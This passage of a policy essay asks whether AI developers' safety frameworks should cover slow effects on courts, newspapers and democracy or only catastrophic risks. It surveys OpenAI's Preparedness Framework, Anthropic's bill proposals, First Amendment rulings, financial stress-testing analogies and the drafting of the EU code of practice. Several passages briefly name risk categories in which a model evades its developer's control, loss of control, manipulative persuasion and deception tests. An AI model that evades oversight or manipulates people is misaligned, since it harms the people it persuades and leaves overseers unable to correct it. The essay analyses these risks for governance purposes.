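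A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the decision. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more mixed in its effects than help with a weapon. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories, but the same skill would be useful to a propagandist.

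In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to dropping persuasion and says the only technical ground he could find for doing so was the fifth test. He accepts the purpose of that test, since a harm that society can repair as it goes along may not belong in such a framework. But he argues that persuasion could prevent the repair, because people whom a model had convinced would see nothing to fix and might resist anyone who tried. He also doubts that laws and public education would be enough to protect people from a model that could convince almost anyone of anything.

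His objection has little force against current models, which are far from able to convince nearly everyone. But thresholds are meant to prepare for models that nobody has built yet, and OpenAI could have kept its old "Critical" level for persuasion without delaying any product it had at the time. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems came close to posing them. The "medium" ratings make that suspicion understandable but do not confirm it, because OpenAI did not need to drop the category to keep releasing models. Version 2 also allows the release of models rated "High" if the safeguards are good enough.

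### Rules that someone can check

A rule that can delay a launch will cause disputes, so the parties need a way to settle them. OpenAI tests whether a model can help at five stages of making and using a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. The questions include how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. An outside evaluator can ask the model the same questions and compare the results.

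If an authority had to decide whether a new chatbot would weaken the press, a publisher might cite lost subscriptions, the developer might cite the number of people who read news summaries, and a journalists' union might cite the number of employed reporters. These figures could all be correct and still support different conclusions. An authority free to choose among them could justify blocking almost any model or allowing all of them.

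Karnofsky (2024) notes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that risk assessment in older industries tends to be narrow. American nuclear regulators focus on events that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators generally assess a medicine's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. The risks people attribute to AI are broader and vaguer, and even one of them raises many hard questions. To assess whether AI could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, a company would need to know which weapons and kinds of attacker to consider, and how much a model could help each kind of attacker. Karnofsky thinks well-grounded answers may be out of reach until dangerous systems already exist. Advocates of narrow documents can reasonably ask how companies that struggle with these questions could also assess AI's effects on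 courts and newspapers.

Karnofsky nevertheless wants companies to adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products, rather than wait for better science. A company could start studying its effects on institutions in the same way. It can revise a poor voluntary commitment within weeks, but a poor law that gives a regulator power to block releases may hold back useful models for years. His approach therefore favours early experiments with societal studies over making such studies a condition of release from the start.

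Companies also have limited attention. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention. The main shortage is of senior people's time, since a large developer can hire political scientists without cutting its biology staff. At OpenAI, one group of senior staff reviews the evidence on every tracked risk and the company's leaders then decide, so more evidence leaves them less time for each part of it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also suggests that developers do not yet fully control the risks they already track. However, OpenAI offers no evidence that a wider policy would make its work on weapons or cyberattacks worse. A company could also limit the problem by giving societal studies to a separate team with its own reviewers.

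### Who should judge public debate

Almost everyone agrees that a model should not help people make a nerve agent, but people disagree about what is good for a democracy. If a chatbot makes it easy to sue a landlord, tenants' groups will call that access to justice, and landlords may call it a flood of weak claims. A developer that had to certify that its model's effect on the courts was acceptable would have to take a side. Its executives answer to investors and have no mandate from voters, and their judgment would affect people in many countries with different ideas about courts, parties and the press.

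Developers already make such choices. OpenAI prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it studies political and social bias in its models. Its staff must decide what counts as manipulation or bias, and outsiders could at least see from a published study what followed from those decisions. The argument from legitimacy is therefore strong against letting a company declare its own effect on democracy acceptable, but much weaker against requiring it to report what people use its models for.

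Giving the decision to a government creates a different danger. An administration might dislike how a popular chatbot describes its immigration policy. If the law lets officials delay any model that would damage public debate, they could claim that those answers do such damage and delay the model. The developer may then soften the answers to end the delay, even if no official ordered it to.

Critics made a similar complaint about a Californian law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. The technology writer Mike Masnick, quoted by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, described the law's purpose as "using that transparency as a weapon to pressure companies" over content the state disliked. The pressure is greater when officials can also stop a product. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to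 US lawmakers*, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, four months after the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon. These events help explain why a developer would want safety powers to be narrow, though they do not prove that anyone abused one.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) suggests several ways to limit a regulator. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, rather than on its own view of the danger. It might also have to go to court for every remedy, and it could not favor or penalize a developer on grounds unrelated to the listed risks. Such limits are easier to write for biological weapons than for public debate, because a judge can check whether an evaluator found a particular danger. If the judge had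 to decide whether a model was bad for public debate, they would face the same political question as the agency.

### The constitutional objection

In the United States, a law that required societal studies might also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are fairly lenient when the government requires a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. They apply *strict scrutiny* to most other laws that compel speech on particular subjects, under which the government must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law goes no further than that reason requires. In 2024 the same three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on two reporting duties that resemble a societal study.

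The first case concerned a Californian law on children's privacy. Before offering children a new online service, a business had to report on the risks to them, including whether the design could expose them to harmful content, and draw up a timed plan to reduce those risks before any child used the service. A trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta sued. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith wrote for the court that the duty to give an opinion on harmful content and reduce children's exposure to it probably violated the First Amendment. The court found that California had in effect made the companies "censors for the State", a phrase AEI quotes from the ruling. It left in place the ban on enforcing that duty but sent most of the other disputed provisions back to the lower court.

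The second case concerned the social media law that Masnick criticised. Companies had to report twice a year on whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, misinformation and foreign political interference, and to give statistics on the posts they had flagged. The trial judge had applied the lenient test, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court instead applied strict scrutiny and found that the law would probably fail because it was not drawn narrowly enough for its stated purpose of transparency. According to a passage in Eric Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* (2024), each company had to reveal its "policy opinion about contentious issues" in the reports. The judges did not decide whether a state may require companies to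 disclose their terms of service and explain how they enforce them if it does not ask about particular kinds of content.

Lawyers disagree about how far these rulings reach. Goldman, a law professor who opposed both laws, expects the children's case to help defeat other required impact assessments, including those for AI (*Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, 2024). *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024), by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the children's law, suggests a narrower reading. It attributes the result to the duty to evaluate whether companies might steer children towards harmful content. If EPIC is right, a state could probably require a developer to count how many people use its chatbot to draft court papers, but a duty to assess whether the chatbot spreads misinformation would be much more vulnerable to legal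 challenge.

Both rulings came at a preliminary stage, when judges decide only which side is likely to win, and neither case concerned AI models. In February 2025 California settled with X Corp. and agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting duties. A month later, the trial court again blocked the whole children's law, and California appealed.

The First Amendment objection also applies only to legal requirements in the United States, so it does not stop a company from adding societal studies to its own scaling policy. A law that makes developers publish the results of weapons tests compels speech too. Such a law is probably easier to defend because test results are closer to plain facts, but the two California rulings do not settle the question.

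### Narrow definitions in American law

American legislators have mostly defined catastrophic risk narrowly. California's SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of a few listed causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same figures. So does a draft bill that House members circulated in June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

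These thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's, which start at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if they were lowered further, the list of causes would still exclude most effects on institutions. Years of court delays, for example, might cost more than $1 billion, but they are not a single incident and do not come from a weapon or an escaped model.

Anthropic has proposed a federal law along similar lines. Its *Advanced AI Framework* lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make any of these worse. Anthropic chose them because the harm would be severe and difficult to reverse, and AI could plausibly enable it in the near term. These reasons overlap with OpenAI's tests, but Anthropic does not mention measurability. Anthropic expects the list to change as people learn more about what AI can do.

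In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill based on this framework. According to CNA's summary of the report, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House.

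Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticised Anthropic's draft bill because the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and because the bill would not cover fraud committed with AI. Anthropic could reply that other laws deal with fraud and individual deaths. Its framework recommends that developers who comply with the new federal rules remain fully liable under existing state law. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that the bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Narrow federal rules leave room for broader state rules only if Congress allows them; otherwise, state safety law may omit the same subjects as the federal rules.

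Narrow requirements may also be easier to enact. In November 2026, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chaired the committee responsible for much technology law, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Both parties have reasons to fear a biological attack, but each would suspect the other of using a rule on public debate to its own advantage. Even the narrower effort has not yet produced a law, though. Talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

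### What nobody has paid to measure

A policy that covers only measurable risks tends to exclude those nobody has paid to measure. Developers can test whether a model helps with biological weapons partly because they and others paid to design the tests. No comparable effort has gone into measuring how chatbots affect court systems. OpenAI's second test is whether the company "can construct or adopt" a suitable evaluation, so the answer depends partly on what it has chosen to fund. A company could therefore neglect a subject for years and then leave it out of its policy because the methods for measuring it are poor.

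In a related criticism, Mowshowitz thinks that companies should also prepare for dangers they cannot yet describe in detail, and he regrets that version 2 dropped "unknown unknowns" as a separate risk category. He describes the new approach as revising the framework once an unknown danger becomes known. If the danger is a slow change in institutions, that revision could come long after the damage began.

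Advocates of narrow documents can accept much of this and still insist that an effect should be measured before it can be grounds for stopping a release. OpenAI's framework already has a suitable place for effects at this stage in its *Research Categories*, which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five tests. For these, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen, improve measurement and publish summaries where feasible. The group includes nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study them without classified information. It does not include persuasion, which OpenAI says it continues to study elsewhere. Difficulty of measurement cannot explain that choice, since the group exists for risks that are difficult to measure.

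Most institutional effects would fall outside OpenAI's framework even if they were measured better, because they are neither instantaneous nor irremediable. A developer could know exactly how much its chatbot lengthened court delays and still conclude that the courts had time to adapt. That conclusion is reasonable only if someone is tracking the delays and has the means to respond. Courts can count their cases, but they cannot see how many complaints came from a particular chatbot, and a narrow policy does not require the developer to tell them.

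## The case for requiring the studies outside the company's safety documents

People who hold the middle position would keep weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in the company's safety documents but have someone else study effects on institutions, looking at all developers' models together and at how people use them. They think a document about one model, written by the company that wants to sell it, is the wrong place for such a study. A separate law could require developers to share information with whoever does it. Few authors argue for the whole position, so its supporters mostly borrow from work on financial supervision, misuse and how societies adapt to new technology.

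### Many models, one court

Suppose a county court receives 20 per cent more complaints than it did two years ago because litigants now write them with chatbots from twelve developers. If each developer studies only its own model and finds that it added one or two per cent, all twelve reports could be accurate without any of them showing that the court is in trouble.

Financial regulators met this problem in 2008. Many banks that looked sound on their own held similar mortgage investments and borrowed from one another, so when prices fell they all tried to sell at once, which pushed prices down further. Regulators now separate *microprudential* supervision, which checks whether a single firm could survive its own losses, from *macroprudential* supervision, which checks whether many firms together could bring down the system. At the Bank of England, for example, the Prudential Regulation Authority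 supervises individual banks while the Financial Policy Committee monitors the system as a whole.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) classifies scaling policies and tests for dangerous capabilities as microprudential because each concerns a single model or release. It describes the tools for managing risks that build up across developers as underdeveloped.

Even the firm-level rules in banking assign responsibility differently from a scaling policy. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) starts from 2011 guidance from two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Under this guidance, banks should identify, measure, monitor and control the risk that a model is wrong for as long as they use it, because they cannot eliminate that risk. The bank that uses the model has these duties, whoever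 built it. A welfare office could have similar duties for the AI system that advises its staff on claims.

Public authorities run the tests that cover many firms at once. The Federal Reserve regularly writes a severe recession scenario and estimates large banks' losses under it. In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England asked about fifty banks, insurers, pension funds and other investors how they would respond to the same market shock, then worked out how their responses would affect one another. The Bank found that some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, which neither the funds nor the banks could have discovered by studying only themselves.

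According to *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), these tests cover economic shocks but not the possibility that many firms' AI models fail in the same way at the same time. The paper proposes giving all the models the same extreme signal, measuring how similar the models are, and requiring firms with highly correlated models to hold more capital. These proposals depend on the assumptions of a theoretical model of financial markets. The worry about simultaneous failure applies equally to welfare offices that all take advice from one AI model.

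Banks also use *reverse* stress tests, which start from an institution's failure and work backwards to the conditions that would cause it. A court could use one to work out how many extra filings would make hearings miss their legal deadlines. Its administrators could do this from their own records, without knowing which chatbot had written which complaint. No developer could do this for every court in every country where people use its model.

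Finance is a precedent for moving studies outside the firm, but not for studies that lead only to a published report. The Federal Reserve runs its own stress tests of large banks, and since 2020 it has used the results to help set how much capital each bank must hold, so a poor result costs the bank money.

### Safety depends on how people use a model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree with supporters of release requirements that safety depends on the setting. Unlike those supporters, they argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that nobody can therefore make AI safe by working on the model alone.

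Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model that writes the email never sees that page. To refuse all phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses work better because they operate where the attack arrives.

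The same reasoning applies to courts. A chatbot cannot easily distinguish a tenant with a real grievance from someone who files hundreds of baseless suits, since both ask for a clear complaint against a landlord. The court can see who filed each suit, and it can penalise the person filing baseless ones without making it harder for the tenant to sue.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that a law holding developers responsible for the risks of particular settings would demand the impossible, since developers cannot know every setting. Testing in advance can mislead even when the setting is known. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. During testing, the tool had used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave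 away the answer. Public bodies can test badly too. New York City's chatbot for businesses told some of them to break the law.

However, *AI safety is not a model property* is mainly about deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside people's reliance on flawed legal or medical advice and accept that studying models makes sense there. They mention an AI Democracy Projects investigation, which found that most models often answered election questions incorrectly. Their argument therefore does not cover a chatbot that gives voters the wrong registration deadline, an error its developer could find before release. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. For institutional effects, this would mean that developers test what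 their models tell people about public procedures, while an outside body studies court backlogs and the loss of skills in public offices.

### Why the company should not be the judge

In 2023, the British government proposed that AI companies adopt "responsible capability scaling", an early form of the scaling policies described above. The science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe responded in *Figuring on Biggering* (2023) that governments could not trust companies to scale responsibly by themselves. Drawing on the technology critic Rachel Coldicutt, he argued that the people who build AI may be the worst placed to assess its risks, because all their incentives favour putting it off. He wanted the public institute that Britain was about to create to assess the risks instead, with a much wider range of perspectives.

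Stilgoe also argued that growth changes the kind of risk a product poses. Facebook posed a different risk with billions of users than it did in a Harvard dormitory, and a street full of cars creates problems that a single car does not. This is a reason to doubt company studies, but also any study that ends at release, because an inspector who examined Facebook in the dormitory would have learned little about its later effect on elections.

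Narayanan and Kapoor identify a more specific conflict of interest. A developer has a reason to check whether its model produces dangerous text, because it can retrain the model and avoid bad publicity. But if it finds a harmful use that it cannot prevent, it has to admit that it is knowingly selling a product people can use that way, so it would rather not look. Most institutional effects are of this second kind, since retraining would not stop a chatbot that writes good complaints from adding to a court's workload.

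A company that weighs its model's social benefits against its risks, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports, is also judging its own worth to society. British nuclear law separates the two judgments by having a minister decide whether a new practice is justified. An AI developer has no comparable outside check on its claim that a model does more good than harm.

Judgments made outside the company can also be biased. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that, until shortly before they wrote, a few organisations in the effective altruism movement had funded much of the evidence that language models increase biological risk. A ministry that studied AI's effect on public debate would have political interests. But a public body can publish its methods and apply them to every developer. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* made a similar case for public evaluation in 2023, noting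 that companies' safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency.

### Spending on adaptation

This position differs most clearly from the other two in its argument that society can often do more about a harm than the developer can. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish measures that change what models can do or who can get them from measures that reduce the damage once people have them. They call the second kind adaptation and compare it to the flood defences that countries build as well as cutting emissions.

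"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path to harm into steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Release controls work on the first two steps. Adaptation works on the rest, by making the harmful use harder, limiting the first harm, or repairing the damage. In the paper's election example, people use AI to make false material, voters believe it, and some lose their vote or their trust in the result. To make the harmful use harder, a government could make interference a crime and social media companies could check that accounts belong to real people. Public information campaigns could stop voters from believing the material. After the vote, investigators could openly examine a disputed result or, in an extreme case, officials could hold the election again.

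Adaptation matters more as models become cheaper to build. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They also cite a count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, that had used more computing power than GPT-3. A release condition binds only the developers that a government can find and control, but a court that can handle more filings can do so whoever made the chatbot.

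Society also needs time to adapt, and people disagree about how much it will have. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before a technology has much effect. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned them around it. In August 2024, more than two years ago, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. *AI is not normal technology* objects that effects can start gradually and then speed up.

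A litigant can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a court may need a new budget or a change in the law before it can respond. Even if organisations adopt AI slowly, they may not have time to deal with its fast adoption by others. Slow adoption also does not justify ignoring the harms of today's AI. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the normal-technology argument does not extend to laws against those harms, which include misinformation and deepfakes.

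### Public institutes, data duties and company researchers

The institute that Stilgoe hoped would take a wider view became the UK AI Security Institute. Its Societal Resilience team monitors how people use advanced AI and advises the government on the risks. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's four priorities: excessive reliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The team is also interested in education, justice and the public's sources of information, but they are not among its priorities. It chose harms that it thought it could track and reduce, so moving the work to a public body has not removed the preference for measurable risks that shaped OpenAI's list.

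In March 2026, the AI Security Institute published an analysis of 177,000 tools for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to learn what people use them for. It also announced grants to twenty outside projects on protecting infrastructure and social systems in *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Each grant was worth up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested.

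A public institute needs information that only companies have. Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring developers to publish aggregate figures on how people use their models. Dean Ball, a policy researcher sceptical of central regulators, also lists usage data for economic analysis among the tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes regulating the company instead of the model, because developers update some models almost weekly. A quarterly report on how people use all of a company's products would stay relevant through those updates better than a study attached to one version.

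Under Ball's voluntary scheme, companies that accepted oversight by government-approved private bodies would gain protection from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. That gives companies a stronger reason to join than goodwill alone, but a company that expected embarrassing usage figures could still stay out.

Some developers already employ social scientists. Besides its research on societal impacts, Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, which uses records of conversations with its model Claude to track how people in different occupations use AI. The findings have no formal role in its release decisions, and the company decides which questions its researchers study. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) acknowledges that data from one company are incomplete.

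### Two proposals from the industry

Anthropic published its *Economic Policy Framework* on June 10, 2026, the same day as its *Advanced AI Framework*, The Indian Express reported. The company divided the subjects between the two documents much as supporters of this position would. The *Advanced AI Framework* covers only catastrophic risk, and even its part on resilience is mostly about biological and cyber attacks. The *Economic Policy Framework* deals with jobs. In it, Anthropic proposes that AI developers and other firms report on how they use AI and how it affects their workers, and that a small government unit track AI across the economy and stress-test the institutions that would have to absorb a shock.

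Such a test might measure, for example, how many claims a week each unemployment office can process. Many American states run their offices on old computer systems that could not keep up with claims during the pandemic and took months to pay out emergency extensions. A government could run the test now, before any wave of AI-related job losses.

Anthropic's economic proposals also tie responses to the level of unemployment: about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent, and a more severe case in which work may no longer provide most people's income. If disruption at around the 10 per cent level exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, the company would support rules to slow the displacement of workers, provided they applied to every firm. A finding made outside a safety case could therefore affect how fast companies use AI. But neither framework covers courts, the press or elections, so keeping the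 studies out of safety documents leaves most institutional effects without a document of their own.

In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

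Hassabis separates the social questions from the technical tests. He asks what economic models a world of plenty would need and what values people want to live by, and says that technologists alone cannot and should not answer these questions and that every part of society should be involved. He proposes a board, industry funding and a review period for the technical tests but none of these for the wider discussion, which makes the discussion far easier to postpone.

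### Whether anyone would act on the results

The main weakness of separate studies is that everyone may ignore them. Stilgoe uses asbestos to show that industries overlook risks. The first warnings appeared at the end of the nineteenth century, and a ban took about a hundred years. But people had these warnings and were not obliged to act on them. The same could happen to a public report on AI and the courts. Bernardi and colleagues observe that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

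TechCentral reported a related criticism of Hassabis's plan from Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission. Wheeler said international standards on banking and money laundering worked because countries and firms that ignored them faced real consequences. He said, "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." If that is true of tests for biological weapons, which nearly everyone takes seriously, it is probably even more true of studies of societal effects, such as those on local newspapers.

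Supporters can reply that release is only one of the decisions a study might change, and often a poor one to aim at. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs that pause trading when prices move too fast, without needing to approve each trading program in advance. A study of court filings could lead judges to check citations automatically or a legislature to pay for more clerks. In the flash crash, though, regulators already had power over the exchanges, and the damage was visible within minutes. An authority studying public debate would usually lack that kind of power and be unable to see damage so quickly.

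Cost is another problem. If courts hire clerks to deal with machine-written complaints, taxpayers pay for an effect that developers profit from. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society. They think developers have a moral duty to bear part of it but know of no legal way to make them. They do suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. Without a charge of this kind, moving the studies out of the safety documents also moves the cost to the public.

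Bernardi and colleagues warn that adaptation should not give developers free rein to take risks, and they want governments to ensure that outside assessments inform important deployment decisions. A separate study could meet that condition without the power to block releases if the law specified who had to respond to it and by when. Once a model's weights are public, courts, schools or election officials may be the only ones left who can respond.

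## How Europe's code of practice decided the question

The European Union had to choose among these positions when it wrote detailed rules for the most capable models. Its AI Act, which came into force on August 1, 2024, requires the developers of those models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*. The Act left most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025 with comments from about 1,000 participants. They disagreed over whether every developer must assess risks to democracy and fundamental rights, or only a short list of dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks.

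Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it does companies that prove their compliance in other ways. If the code leaves a subject out, most developers will probably leave it out too.

### Two passages in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because they foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for example through products that other companies build on the model.

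Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists major accidents, the spread of false content, and negative effects on democratic processes among its examples of systemic risks. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties.

The two passages are hard to reconcile. A chatbot that gives a whole region the wrong voter registration date harms a democratic process, as the recital describes. But weaker models make the same mistake, probably more often, so the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities.

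The Act has a separate test for which models these duties apply to. It presumes they apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer. The Commission can add other models, for instance because they have a great many users.

### From six compulsory risks to four

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Where effects on democracy appear |
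|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Election interference and loss of trust in the media, under persuasion and manipulation; other effects among risks that developers may add |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Election interference, under manipulation; other effects among risks that developers must consider adding |
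| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Democratic processes, on an optional list |
| Final code, July 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Democratic processes, among examples that developers must draw on when they list possible risks |

The November draft, which the European Commission published for comment, came closest to covering slow institutional change. Its category of persuasion and manipulation included misinformation, so a developer could not have ignored a model's false answers just because nobody meant to deceive. Under the draft, a systemic risk could also be gradual and unintentional, with no clear actor behind it.

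The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) removed misinformation and trust in the media from the compulsory category. It put democratic processes, economic stability and human agency on a list of additional risks for developers to consider. That list also included failures caused by "system-wide reliance on a small number of models", which would cover welfare offices that all take advice from the same model. Developers would have had to define what level they considered unacceptable for each risk they identified.

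The December draft said its authors had chosen the compulsory risks by considering whether the harm would be fast or irreversible, and whether developers could meaningfully assess it. OpenAI uses similar tests to decide which capabilities to track. Critics objected that the two lists created a ranking of risks that the Act does not contain.

The gap between compulsory and additional risks widened in the March draft, which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described as more streamlined. The drafters took discrimination off the compulsory list and made the additional risks optional. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris pointed out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025) that the optional list now included privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and critical infrastructure. Developers had to define levels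 of risk only for the four compulsory risks.

### The drafters' reasons

The drafters' legal reason came from Article 3(65). If a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, a harm that ordinary models also cause does not qualify, however serious it is.

The drafters also had a practical reason, which is reported and disputed in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and other groups. They argued that risks to rights appear more clearly in finished products than in the underlying model, so the companies that build those products are better placed to deal with them. For example, a company that sells a case-management tool to courts knows more about the courts than the developer of the model inside the tool. Supporters of release requirements also say that safety depends on the setting, but the drafters concluded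 that the product companies should do the work, not the model developers.

The same letter quoted the drafting chairs, who had explained that they wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories replied that almost none of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights. Companies had chosen to make these voluntary frameworks narrow, and the chairs' approach carried that choice into a code that helps define legal duties.

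The drafters also said that other laws dealt better with the optional risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) examined those laws one by one. A product built on a powerful model, such as a news summary service, may not count as "high-risk" under the AI Act, and then the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems don't require anyone to assess its effects on rights. Even for a high-risk product, only public authorities and some private bodies must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The product's maker must manage only the risks that it can reduce through its own design or by providing adequate technical information, and it may know little about how the developer trained the model. The Digital Services Act requires broad risk assessments, but only from online platforms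 and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

This answer shows that other laws leave gaps, but not that model developers can fill all of them. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators check once instead of certifying every car that contains them. The comparison works well for faults in the model itself, such as false answers about voting, but less well for court backlogs, because testing a model does not reveal the combined effects of many people using it.

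The Center for Democracy & Technology also disputed the claim that risks to rights have little to do with advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers. That is good evidence that some harms grow as models improve, though the same harms can also occur in weaker models.

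### The legislators' letter and a withdrawal

On March 25, 2025, people who had negotiated the AI Act published a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, signed it along with six other current and former members of Parliament, from the centre-right to the Greens. Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council, also signed. They wrote that they had never agreed to make the assessment of risks to democracy voluntary, and that Virkkunen should, if necessary, reject a code that did so.

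The legislators argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models the rules cover with the question of which risks developers must assess. A model's capabilities help to decide whether the rules cover it. Once they do, its developer must assess all the systemic risks it poses to health, safety, rights and society, including those that do not come from its most advanced abilities. The legislators compared this to the Digital Services Act, under which a platform qualifies because of its size and must then assess a broad range of risks.

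Their reading would explain why the Commission can add a model because of its number of users. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that apparently used too little computing power to qualify automatically. The Commission could still have added it because of its reach, but under the March draft DeepSeek could then have ignored the risks to rights that came with that reach.

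The legislators' argument is weakest on the opening of the definition, which says that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. They quoted the list of harms that follows but did not explain what the opening words would mean on their reading. Courts also usually give more weight to the text of a law than to what legislators later say they intended. The drafters therefore had the better argument that the definition includes a capability condition, but the recital suggests that at least some risks to democracy should meet it.

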